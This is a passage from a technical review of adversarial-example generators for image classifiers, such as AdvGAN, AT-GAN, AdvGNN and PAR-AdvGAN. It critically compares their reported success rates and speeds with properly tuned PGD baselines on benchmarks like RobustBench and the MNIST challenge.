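Another way to save computation is to do less of it in each step. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, observed that successive PGD steps change the image so little that many layers of the network compute almost the same output each time. In a normally trained ResNet-18, the first step changed the input to the last layer by 38.5%, but three steps later the change was 8.1%. Their method, Spiking-PGD, checks how much each layer's input has changed and reuses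 the old output if the change is below a threshold.

A reused output no longer depends on the current image, so its gradient is zero. Spiking-PGD therefore inserts an approximate gradient for the skipped layer. With the same number of counted operations, it was stronger than PGD on three image datasets, especially when that number was small. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it nearly matched the best clean and robust accuracy of PGD training with less than 30% of the counted operations.

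Hou and colleagues count operations rather than seconds, and the real saving may be much smaller. Their algorithm skips layers in the forward pass but still runs a backward calculation for each one. A backward pass to the image takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so skipping every forward calculation would save only about half the computation in a PGD step. They also compared their method with at most 20 steps of PGD, so their results don't show how it compares with thorough tests.

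### How RobustBench scores a model

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, so an adaptive attack can correct AutoAttack's result. AutoAttack also warns when its result may be unreliable, and the maintainers then invite further tests.

The main ranking in *RobustBench* leaves out models that usually have zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimisation for every prediction. According to the paper, these defences mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard test works reliably on them.

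AutoAttack is hard to improve on for the models that remain. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the 2021 edition had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest known combination of attacks, a difference of two images in 10,000. Finding even 50 more errors on such a model would be a notable result for a generator.

AutoAttack was still in common use in 2026. RobustBench's software documentation identifies an example model by its 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model because it has fixed settings and diverse attacks.

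*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all of AutoAttack's images at that size. This objection matters for judging whether an attack would work in practice, but it matters less for robust accuracy, which measures only whether a permitted perturbation can fool the classifier. AutoAttack also isn't designed to avoid detection, and the adaptive study showed that attacks designed to do so can get past many detectors.

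### What a fair PGD baseline must specify

A paper that compares a generator with PGD should first state which loss PGD used, since the re-tests suggest that the loss often matters most. Cross-entropy alone is not enough on a defended model, so the baseline should also include a loss based on the difference between class scores, such as DLR or Carlini and Wagner's, preferably in a targeted version.

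The step size needs either an automatic rule like Auto-PGD's or a search over several values on the model under attack. Reusing another paper's value saves effort, but it means comparing a generator trained for this model with a PGD attack that wasn't tuned for the model.

Reporting accuracy under PGD and PGD's running time at several step counts, such as 10, 20, 50 and 100, is more useful than reporting them at only one. Readers can then see which PGD setting the generator matches and how long that setting takes. A generator that matches ten-step PGD shouldn't get credit for being 100 times faster than a 1,000-step run.

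The paper should also state the number of restarts, whether each one starts at a random point or aims at a different class, and whether PGD stops attacking images it has already broken. It should give the software's name and version too, because AttackBench found differences between implementations.

These details matter much less on undefended models, where a few PGD steps usually fool the network on nearly every image. On defended models, a generator can fail for the same reasons as PGD. It learns from gradients passed back through the target, so if the cross-entropy gradient is zero at every image, the attack part of its training has no effect. A tester who uses that loss for both methods may see them perform equally badly and conclude that the model is robust.

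## AdvGAN and the MNIST attack challenge

Attack generators for images date from 2017, when researchers had no standard way to run PGD as a baseline. The AutoAttack re-tests came three years later. Baluja and Fischer described one of the earliest generators in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017). They compared it to artistic style transfer, where a single trained network had already replaced a slow optimisation for each picture.

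### Adversarial Transformation Networks

An adversarial transformation network (ATN) takes an image and outputs an altered copy, which the target classifier should give a chosen wrong label t. Training adjusts the ATN to minimise

β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)).

In this formula, g(x) is the altered image, f returns the classifier's list of class probabilities, and L₂ measures the Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers. One term keeps the altered image close to the original, and the other pulls the classifier's output towards r(f(x), t), which is its output for the original image changed so that class t has the highest probability.

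To compute r, Baluja and Fischer multiplied the highest probability by 1.5, assigned the result to the target class t, and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.80 for a 3, 0.15 for an 8 and 0.05 for a 7, and the attacker wants a 7. The 7 receives 1.20, and after rescaling the probabilities are 0.56 for a 7, 0.37 for a 3 and 0.07 for an 8. Keeping the other classes in order should require smaller changes to the image than giving the 7 a probability close to 1. The method also doesn't need correct labels, because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

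Baluja and Fischer trained one ATN for each of the ten MNIST digits and tried three network designs. With β at 0.01, the ATNs produced the chosen label on 62% to 69% of images, depending on the design. With β at 0.001, the rate rose to 89% to 96%, but the digits looked less like the originals. The training loss uses β to penalize changes to the image but does not cap them, so none of these figures corresponds to a perturbation budget. Baluja and Fischer did not run a gradient attack on the same classifiers. They argued that an ATN about as large as its target should be faster than FGSM because it needs no backward pass, but they published no run times.

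On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked a large classifier with ATNs for four target classes. ATNs that redrew the whole image succeeded on 57% to 92% of images. Those that only added a perturbation succeeded on 43% to 86% for three of the classes, but on 0.2% or less for "volcano", even though that was the class used to choose the training settings. The perturbation networks had mostly learned to add nearly the same pattern to every image. They were therefore close to the crudest possible generator, which has the largest amortisation gap.

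The attacks also transferred poorly. One set of ATNs produced the chosen label on 82.5% of images when tested on the MNIST classifier used in training, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% with four others. The rate was 15.7% for one of those four, which differed from the original target only in its random starting weights. ATNs trained against three classifiers at once reached 34.7% and 64.1% on two classifiers not used in training.

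### How AdvGAN works

Xiao and colleagues called their generator AdvGAN, after the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces artificial data, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. AdvGAN adds the target classifier as a third network.

The image with the generator's perturbation added, x + G(x), goes both to the target classifier f and to the discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is unaltered. Training uses three losses, each averaged over the training images:

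- L_adv = ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t)
- L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x)))
- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The total loss is L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge, where α and β are fixed coefficients. Training adjusts the generator's weights to lower this total and the discriminator's weights to raise it.

L_adv measures how far the classifier is from choosing the target label t. For ℓ, Xiao and colleagues used a targeted form of Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. The loss is zero if t is ahead, so it does not reward widening that lead. L_GAN falls when the discriminator classifies perturbed images as unaltered. Xiao and colleagues replaced its logarithms with squared errors to make training more stable. L_hinge penalises perturbations whose Euclidean length exceeds a chosen limit c.

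The penalty applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length, but the tests cap the change to each pixel. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4, and so does changing about 71 pixels by the full range from black to white. Only the first is within the cap. Xiao and colleagues report that every attack obeyed the cap, but they don't explain how they enforced it on the generator, though clipping its output would be enough.

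The discriminator improved the attack as well as the appearance of the images. With the full loss, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of MNIST images. Without the discriminator's loss term, L_GAN, the rate was 91.1%, and with a loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's it was 86.2%. This is surprising, because the discriminator adds a second objective unrelated to fooling the classifier, and a perfectly trained generator could not succeed more often with that objective than without it. The gain therefore probably came from easier training, and better training without a discriminator might achieve the same.

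Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on 100 larger photographs from an ImageNet-like set, and it fooled an undefended classifier on all of them. They showed people pairs of original and altered photographs and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. The study included no PGD images, so it doesn't show whether AdvGAN's images look more realistic than PGD's at the same budget.

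### The speed comparison

Xiao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 adversarial examples takes less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and more than three hours with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. AdvGAN is therefore over a million times faster than the optimisation attack, but that attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which is harder than finding one within a fixed size limit.

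The comparison does not include PGD. If each PGD step takes as long as FGSM, 100 steps on 1,000 images would take six seconds, and 50 restarts would take five minutes. AdvGAN would then be at least 600 times faster than a single PGD run and 30,000 times faster than PGD with restarts. The true ratios may be smaller, because some of FGSM's 0.06 seconds probably went to loading data and other fixed overhead.

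Xiao and colleagues also give no figure for AdvGAN's training time, though they acknowledge that it needs some. AdvGAN saves at most 0.06 milliseconds per image compared with FGSM, so it would have to generate at least ten million images to make up for even ten minutes of training. Compared with PGD with 50 restarts, it would make up the same ten minutes after about 2,000 images. The case for AdvGAN therefore depends on the comparison with PGD, which Xiao and colleagues left out. An attacker who wants to choose which wrong label the classifier gives also has to train a separate generator for each target class.

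### Tests on defended models

Xiao and colleagues then tested the attacks on models with three kinds of adversarial training. For these tests they assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, which they openly describe as a weaker threat model. They built every adversarial example against an undefended model and then showed it to a defended version. The table gives the success rates against models trained with Mądry and colleagues' method:

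| Target model | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.90% | 20.75% |

AdvGAN did best on four of the five models. FGSM did better on MNIST's model B, although Xiao and colleagues write that AdvGAN had the higher success rate. Across all three kinds of training, AdvGAN did best in 14 of 15 comparisons.

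These results come from transfer attacks. They show that AdvGAN's perturbations carry over to a defended model somewhat better than those of the two other methods, but they don't measure how strong any of the attacks would be in a white-box test. On CIFAR-10, the success rates are 14% to 29%. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network has an error rate of 13% without an attack and 54% under 20-step PGD, so the success rates are closer to its error rate without an attack.

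The test also put the optimisation attack at a disadvantage. That attack took three hours to fool the undefended model, and it shrinks its perturbation until the image is barely on the wrong side of that model's decision boundary. A defended model has a different boundary, which such an image will often fail to cross. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting that pushes images further past the first boundary, but Xiao and colleagues set it to zero.

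### AdvGAN and PGD on Mądry's networks

The closest thing to a direct comparison between AdvGAN and PGD comes from a public contest. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited attacks on an MNIST network they had trained against PGD. They published its architecture and training code but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of the 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the score was the network's accuracy on those copies. In October the organisers released the weights, then opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks.

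They had also released a public network with the same architecture and the same kind of training. Its weights were different, so it was a different network. Xiao and colleagues used the public network for their white-box test, while both leaderboards use the secret one:

| Attack | Public network | Secret network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy loss | 95.23% | 96.36% |
| FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's loss | 96.29% | 96.40% |
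| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 93.66% | 92.52% (100 steps) |
| PGD, Carlini and Wagner's loss | 93.79% | 93.04% (100 steps) |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss, 50 restarts | – | 89.62% |
| PGD, Carlini and Wagner's loss, 50 restarts | – | 89.71% |
| Optimisation attack | 91.69% | – |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% | 92.76% (without the weights) |
| Tuned PGD | – | 88.21% |
| Best leaderboard entry, 2021 | – | 88.00% |

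On the public network, AdvGAN leads PGD by 4.73 points, or 473 images. But Xiao and colleagues don't give PGD's number of steps or restarts. Their PGD figure of 93.66% is close to the 93.2% that Mądry and colleagues reported for 40 steps from a single start, so they may have used a fairly weak version of PGD.

Restarts helped PGD much more than extra steps did against the secret network. With 100 steps from one start, PGD left an accuracy of 92.52%. With 50 restarts, it found 290 more errors and left 89.62%. *WITCHcraft* (2019), which proposes a version of PGD with random step sizes, reports 91.91% for ordinary PGD with 500 steps from a single start.

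If 50 restarts had gained as much on the public network, PGD would have reached 90.76% there and AdvGAN's lead would have been 1.83 points instead of 4.73. Better settings might have removed most of the remaining lead. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) tuned ordinary PGD and cut the secret network's accuracy to 88.21%, which is 4.31 points below 100-step PGD from one start. The same gain on the public network would leave AdvGAN 0.42 points ahead. As a starting point, they recommend step sizes that shrink during the run, a loss based on the difference between class scores, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel. They write that the usual fixed settings were suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year.

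These subtractions only illustrate the possible size of the effect, because two networks with the same architecture can differ in robustness. FGSM with cross-entropy left 95.23% accuracy on one network and 96.36% on the other. That 1.13-point difference is larger than the gaps between AdvGAN's 88.93% and either PGD's 89.62% or the best entry's 88.00%, so those gaps don't establish that AdvGAN is stronger than PGD or weaker than the best entry.

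Even so, 88.93% is a striking score for a method that needs no search at test time, though it is hard to interpret without knowing how many generators produced it. The contest counts any wrong label as a success, while most of Xiao and colleagues' paper is about generators that are each trained for one target class. They don't say whether they ran several generators on every image and kept whichever perturbation worked, which would have given AdvGAN the equivalent of restarts.

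### What later entries added

Later entries on the white-box leaderboard improved slightly on PGD. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018), which optimises over a distribution of adversarial examples instead of treating each image alone, reached 88.79%. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) combines gradient attacks with methods that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, and its entries reached 88.59% and then 88.42%.

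The interval paper also argues that PGD is not the ultimate first-order adversary, contrary to Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. Its evidence includes runs from 100,000 random starting points and an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD on three adversarially trained MNIST networks. The leaderboard supports this argument less than it seems to, because the interval attack had beaten PGD only with particular settings. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD scored 0.21 points better than the interval attack without using interval bounds.

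Gowal and colleagues' leaderboard entry, MultiTargeted, scored 88.36%. It aims each restart at a different wrong class, and they use randomly generated linear classifiers to explain why this helps. When there were three classes and at least one of the two wrong labels was reachable, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded 96.16% of the time. It failed when both starting points led it towards a wrong class that was unreachable within the budget. Because MultiTargeted tries every wrong class, it always finds a reachable one on linear models. On the MNIST network, however, it did slightly worse than their tuned PGD.

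The best entry, from August 2021, was only 1.62 points better than the organisers' November 2017 baseline, PGD with 50 restarts. On this network, adding restarts to PGD made more difference than nearly four years of new attacks.

### The black-box leaderboard

Before October 2017, entrants had to attack the secret network without its weights. AdvGAN finished first and reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. Florian Tramèr came second by running PGD against three independently trained copies of the network, which reduced accuracy to 93.54%. AdvGAN's lead was 78 images out of 10,000. Mądry and colleagues had received only about fifteen submissions by the time of the conference version of their paper, Madry (2018).

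Changing the substitute model had a much larger effect than AdvGAN's 0.78-point lead. PGD run against the single public network left accuracy at 97.79%, and running the same kind of attack against three copies lowered it by another 4.25 points. Xiao and colleagues don't describe the substitute behind their winning entry, so it is unclear how much of their lead came from the generator and how much from the model they trained it on.

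For black-box attacks, AdvGAN's general method trains a "distilled" model to imitate the target's outputs, then trains the generator against that model. In the simple version, the distilled model learns only from ordinary images. In the dynamic version, the attacker also queries the target with the generator's latest adversarial examples and updates the distilled model and the generator in turn. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, the dynamic version raised the success rate from 10.3% to 78.5% on one network and from 13.3% to 81.8% on another. But it requires many answers from the target, and the contest offered only the network's predictions on files that entrants emailed.

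AdvGAN's 92.76% can be compared with PGD's results on the same network. With full access to the secret weights, 100-step PGD from one start left accuracy at 92.52% with cross-entropy loss and 93.04% with Carlini and Wagner's loss. AdvGAN had no access to the weights, and its result fell between these two. This is good evidence that a generator can compete with single-start PGD on a defended MNIST network. With 50 restarts, white-box PGD lowered accuracy 3.14 points further than AdvGAN did.

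An attack that only queries the network can do better than AdvGAN's entry. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes one that estimates the signs of the gradient from the network's outputs. It cut the secret network's accuracy to 91.47%, averaging 233 queries per successful attack. AdvGAN's entry had no comparable access, so the two scores don't show which method is better.

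### AT-GAN

Two successors to AdvGAN make more use of PGD. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) train a generator that produces adversarial images from scratch. They first train an ordinary GAN to turn random noise z and a label y into a realistic image of that class. They then train a copy of this generator to minimise a weighted sum of two terms. The first is low when the target classifier mislabels the copy's image. The second is the Euclidean distance between that image and the original generator's image for the same z and y, with a little random noise added.

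Their timing table includes PGD. It gives the average time to produce 1,000 examples against an MNIST classifier on one Titan X graphics card:

| Attack | Time |
|---|---|
| AT-GAN | 0.2 seconds |
| FGSM | 0.3 seconds |
| FGSM after a random step | 0.4 seconds |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1.8 seconds |
| Search through a GAN's input noise | At least 2.5 minutes |

AT-GAN was nine times faster than PGD, a much smaller advantage than one would expect from AdvGAN's speed table. PGD computed 20 times as many gradients as FGSM but took only six times as long, so fixed overhead was substantial. By extrapolation, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts would take about seven minutes. These timings exclude training for both generators, as AdvGAN's did.

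The tests on defended models avoid the other fault, because Wang and colleagues gave every attack access to the defended model itself. On four PGD-trained MNIST classifiers, PGD succeeded on 5.9%, 36.2%, 9.6% and 81.1% of images, and AT-GAN succeeded on 91.4%, 95.6%, 90.0% and 99.7%.

But the two methods worked under different constraints. PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.3, while AT-GAN had no such limit and no original image to stay close to. Its distance term only discourages large changes, and it measures them from another artificial image. A classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 isn't meant to resist unlimited ones. PGD-trained models may well be weak against such images, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the figures can't show that AT-GAN is a stronger attack than PGD.

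The success rate also depends on whether the generator's images match the labels it receives. An AT-GAN attack counts as successful when the classifier's label differs from the one given to the generator. If the generator receives a 4 and produces something that looks like a 9, a classifier that labels the image 9 counts as fooled. Wang and colleagues mark some of AT-GAN's sample images as unrealistic but report no human check of the labels behind the success rates.

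Their version of PGD was weak as well. It took 20 steps, always starting from the unchanged image, so restarting it would have repeated the same run. This hardly mattered on undefended MNIST classifiers, where PGD succeeded on every image for three of the four. AT-GAN's success rates there were 98.7% to 99.5%, slightly lower than PGD's, even though AT-GAN had no limit on perturbation size.

AT-GAN is still used. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) applies it, along with PGD and two other iterative attacks, to models that recognise people from skeleton data.

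### AI-GAN

*AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator that takes an image and a target class, so one generator covers all ten classes. In the first ten epochs, the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's adversarial examples from those of a 40-step PGD attack, and the generator learns to produce examples that resemble PGD's. After that, training no longer uses PGD, and the discriminator compares the generator's images with unaltered ones, as in AdvGAN.

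Bai and colleagues adopted this design because AdvGAN trained poorly when they gave it the target class as an extra input. On undefended models, AI-GAN did about as well as separate AdvGAN generators. Its success rate was 99.38% on one MNIST model, compared with 98.67% for AdvGAN, and 96.86% on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 97.68% for AdvGAN.

They also report training times, while Xiao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not. On MNIST, an AI-GAN epoch took 300 seconds with PGD and 37 seconds without it, while an AdvGAN epoch took 35 seconds. Their training comparison ran for 200 epochs, which would take AI-GAN about 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. Training ten AdvGAN generators for 200 epochs each would take about 70,000 seconds.

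If PGD accounts for the extra 263 seconds per epoch, and an epoch covers MNIST's 60,000 training images, then 40 steps of PGD take about 4.4 milliseconds per image. By this rough estimate, training AI-GAN would save time overall after about 2.3 million images compared with PGD from a single start, or about 46,000 images compared with PGD with 50 restarts. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images. PGD would run faster in batches larger than the 64 images used in training, which would raise both thresholds.

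The 2020 version of the paper uses PGD only in training AI-GAN. Its tables of success rates compare AI-GAN with AdvGAN alone, so readers can't tell whether the generator matched PGD. A later revision adds PGD to the comparison.

For defended models, Bai and colleagues follow AdvGAN's procedure and say their attack works without knowledge of the defence, so their figures also seem to measure transfer. AI-GAN beat AdvGAN on all twelve combinations of model and defence, often by a wide margin. Against one FGSM-trained MNIST model, it succeeded on 42.6% of images, compared with 9.0% for AdvGAN. The gains were much smaller on PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models, where AI-GAN reached 17.7% to AdvGAN's 17.6% on one network and 20.5% to 15.0% on the other.

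Against PGD-trained versions of the same MNIST architecture, Xiao and colleagues reported a 5.6% success rate for AdvGAN, and Bai and colleagues reported 17.7%. Bai and colleagues used newly trained defended models and newly trained AdvGAN generators, and either could explain the difference. The gap is larger than AdvGAN's lead over FGSM in any of Xiao and colleagues' results for PGD-trained models.

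## Generators that take several steps: AdvGNN, PAR-AdvGAN and GENADA

AdvGAN and its successors change an image in a single pass, but AdvGNN, PAR-AdvGAN and GENADA work in steps, as PGD does, using each changed image as the input for the next change. AdvGNN needs the target's gradient at every step, while the other two need it only during training. The comparisons for these three generators include gradient attacks beyond plain PGD, most importantly those that use momentum, a technique from research on transfer attacks.

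### Gradient attacks designed for transfer

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added momentum to the basic iterative method and called the result MI-FGSM. The attack keeps a running total g of its gradients, starting from zero, and moves along the signs of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute slopes keeps one steep step from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. At μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method, and at μ = 1, which transferred best, all gradients count equally. If the scaled slopes for one colour value are 3, 2 and −1, the basic method moves the value up twice and then down. With μ = 1 the totals are 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times.

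Dong and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and tested the same images on other models. They used ten steps, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 photographs that every model classified correctly. The table gives success rates.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
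| Basic iterative method | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

Ten steps without momentum fooled the source model every time but transferred worse than a single step. Success on the other models fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Dong and colleagues argue that the attack climbs peaks in the loss that exist only in the source model, and that momentum carries it past them. They also note that steadier step directions make the overall perturbation larger under the same per-pixel limit, which may itself help transfer.

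Later attacks add other safeguards against fitting the source network too closely. DI-FGSM computes gradients on randomly resized copies of the image, TI-FGSM smooths the gradient to approximate averaging over shifted copies, and SINI-FGSM combines a look-ahead form of momentum with rescaled copies. PGD has none of these safeguards and fits the network it attacks so closely that it is a strong baseline in a white-box test but a weak one in a transfer test.

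Using several source models also helps. MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 65.6% of images when it attacked only Inception-v4, and on 87.9% when it attacked three models together.

### AdvGNN: a learned direction for each step

Jaeckle and Kumar (2021), in *Generating adversarial examples with graph neural networks*, keep PGD's loop but replace its direction. A graph neural network works on connected nodes, each of which holds a list of numbers and updates it using its neighbours' lists. AdvGNN has one node for every neuron in the target network and uses the target's own weights as the connections. The attacker picks a wrong class and tries to raise its score above that of the correct class. Each step goes as follows:

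1. Compute the target's gradient at the current image and keep only the signs.
2. Give each input node five numbers: its current value, the sign of its slope, the lowest and highest values it may take, and its value in the solution to a simplified version of the attack problem. Nodes for deeper neurons get bounds and one number from the simplified problem, but no gradient.
3. Turn each node's numbers into a list of 32 with a small neural network.
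4. Update the lists layer by layer from input to output, then back again.
5. Turn each input node's list into a single number, which is the direction for that colour value. Multiply it by 0.01, add it to the image and project the result back into the budget.

Like PGD, AdvGNN uses only the signs of the target's gradient, but it combines them with information about the rest of the network. Jaeckle's Oxford thesis, *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2022), proves that with suitable weights, AdvGNN would pass the signs through unchanged and so reproduce PGD. Training searches for weights that do better. It runs the attack for 40 steps and rewards the loss reached at each one, multiplied by 0.9 to the power of the step number. This factor falls from 0.9 at the first step to about 0.015 at the last, so training favours quick progress.

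An AdvGNN step takes longer than a PGD step because it computes the same gradient and then makes two passes through the graph network. AdvGNN can therefore save time only if it needs fewer steps.

#### The test against PGD and momentum

For the main test, Jaeckle and Kumar trained AdvGNN on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, which they call Base. They then ran the attacks on Base, on a wider network that AdvGNN had never seen, and on a deeper network after fine-tuning AdvGNN on it for 15 minutes. Each attack had 100 seconds per image. PGD ran 100 steps at a time and restarted from random points until it succeeded or ran out of time.

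The original MI-FGSM found no adversarial examples on the tuning images with any settings. Jaeckle suggests that the step size of ε/T caused this, because a colour value can reach the edge of the budget only if all T steps have the same sign. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that steps of this size have the advantage of never leaving the budget, so the attack needs no clipping. The improved version, MI-FGSM+, adds random starts, restarts and clipping, and uses a larger step.

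The table gives average seconds per image and, in brackets, the share of images on which the attack failed.

| Attack | Base | Wide (unseen) | Deep (after fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.4 (83.0%) | 80.4 (75.4%) | 84.3 (80.5%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.4 (95.2%) | 96.4 (93.7%) | 99.3 (97.6%) |
| MI-FGSM+ | 40.4 (27.1%) | 31.1 (20.5%) | 60.6 (47.9%) |
| AdvGNN | 13.5 (9.4%) | 24.1 (18.5%) | 51.7 (43.2%) |

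Jaeckle and Kumar's headline figure, a time saving of more than 65% over all three competing methods, holds only on Base. Compared with MI-FGSM+, AdvGNN took 67% less time on Base, 23% less on the wide network and 15% less on the deep one. It is still faster on a network it was not trained on, but it loses most of its advantage. On the wide network, the changes that turn PGD into MI-FGSM+ saved 49 seconds per image, and AdvGNN saved another seven.

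PGD's very high failure rate comes partly from the choice of images and budgets. For each image, Jaeckle and Kumar used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which PGD, with 2,000 steps and up to 20,000 restarts, could still succeed. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists and that PGD will struggle to find it again. They did not use the other attacks to set the budgets, so the test may be harder for PGD than for the others.

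A slightly larger budget removed most of the difference between the attacks. Jaeckle and Kumar raised every ε by 0.001, at most about a quarter of one colour level, and cut the time limit to 20 seconds. On Base, PGD then failed on 15.0% of images, MI-FGSM+ on 3.0% and AdvGNN on 0.05%. AdvGNN's main strength is thus finding adversarial examples that are only just within the budget. A robustness test at a fixed ε would include few images that require this.

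The published settings contain two contradictions. The stated step size for PGD is 0.1, but on the tuning images in the thesis, PGD failed 98% of the time with that step size and 84% with 0.01. Its 83% failure rate in the main test suggests that Jaeckle and Kumar used 0.01 and misprinted it. The 2021 paper also says that they trained the target networks with Mądry and colleagues' method, whereas the thesis names a method by Wong and Kolter that trains for provable robustness. In a separate test on a PGD-trained version of the wide network, a fine-tuned AdvGNN took 3.9 seconds per image, MI-FGSM+ took 5.8 and PGD took 16.5.

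None of these times includes training. The time saved over MI-FGSM+ would make up for the deep network's fine-tuning after 102 images. The original training took far longer. Just choosing budgets for its 2,500 images required a binary search of about ten rounds, each with up to 100 restarts of 1,000-step PGD, or up to a million steps per image.

### PAR-AdvGAN: a generator applied to its own output

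AdvGAN's generator can also run repeatedly, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, found that the perturbation then grows quickly, because every pass treats its input as a new image. Their generator receives the original image x₀ as well as the current one:

xₜ = clip(xₜ₋₁ + G(xₜ₋₁, x₀)).

Its training loss falls when the source model's cross-entropy rises and when the discriminator accepts the images as real. It also penalises the length of each new change and the total distance from x₀. During training the generator takes ten steps per image, updating its weights after each one, so it learns to continue from images it has already altered. In the tests it took one, two or three steps and used no gradient from the source model.

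Zhang and colleagues measured transfer by using Inception-v3 as the source and averaging the success rate over seven other classifiers, three of them adversarially trained. Each attack has three results, which come from one, two and three steps for PAR-AdvGAN and from three increasing budgets for the others.

| Attack | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
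| PAR-AdvGAN | 55.58% | 66.51% | 72.84% | 335.5 |
| AdvGAN | 31.04% | 57.95% | 63.80% | – |
| SINI-FGSM | 37.44% | 39.95% | 42.94% | 8.6 |
| DI-FGSM | 38.28% | 41.40% | 41.47% | 10.8 |
| TI-FGSM | 35.48% | 39.68% | 40.88% | 10.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.65% | 29.41% | 30.97% | 42.7 |
| PGD | 25.25% | 27.40% | 28.85% | 5.5 |
| FGSM | 18.90% | 20.25% | 21.62% | 176.5 |

PAR-AdvGAN's lead over PGD means little because PGD isn't designed to transfer. Its lead over DI-FGSM and SINI-FGSM is more impressive, at 17 points for the lowest setting and 30 for the highest. But the result depends on the source model, and with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, PAR-AdvGAN and SINI-FGSM both reached 57.21% at the highest setting.

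Zhang and colleagues matched the attacks roughly on what they call the perturbation rate, which appears to be an average change per pixel, rather than on the usual measure, the largest change. PAR-AdvGAN could change each colour value by up to 16, while the caps were 16 to 19 for PGD, 11 to 13 for MI-FGSM and only 9 to 11 for FGSM. PAR-AdvGAN's lead over MI-FGSM would probably remain under an equal cap. Dong and colleagues' MI-FGSM, with the same source model and a cap of 16, fooled ResNet-152 on 35.6% of images, while one step of PAR-AdvGAN fooled it on 68.2%.

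Zhang and colleagues also describe only one set of 1,000 images, with no separate set for training the generator. If they trained and tested on the same images, the success rates may be much higher than the generator would achieve on new ones. With a vision transformer as the source, AdvGAN and DI-FGSM have identical scores at the lowest setting on each of the eight target models, which is almost certainly a copying error.

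The speed comparison is also hard to interpret. PGD ran at 1/32 of FGSM's speed and MI-FGSM at about a quarter, which suggests that PGD took around 30 steps and MI-FGSM about four. PAR-AdvGAN was 61 times faster than PGD but only eight times faster than MI-FGSM, which also transferred better than PGD. Zhang and colleagues give one speed for PAR-AdvGAN without saying how many steps it covers. If it covers one step, PAR-AdvGAN would process about 112 images per second when taking three, fewer than FGSM.

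The speeds exclude PAR-AdvGAN's training, which took 60 epochs. If each epoch covered the 1,000 images with ten steps each, training needed at least 600,000 gradients from the source model. Computing these at FGSM's measured speed would take about 57 minutes, not counting the work done by the generator and discriminator. On that rough estimate, PAR-AdvGAN's total time, including training, matches PGD's after about 19,000 images and MI-FGSM's after about 166,000.

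### GENADA: dividing the budget over T steps

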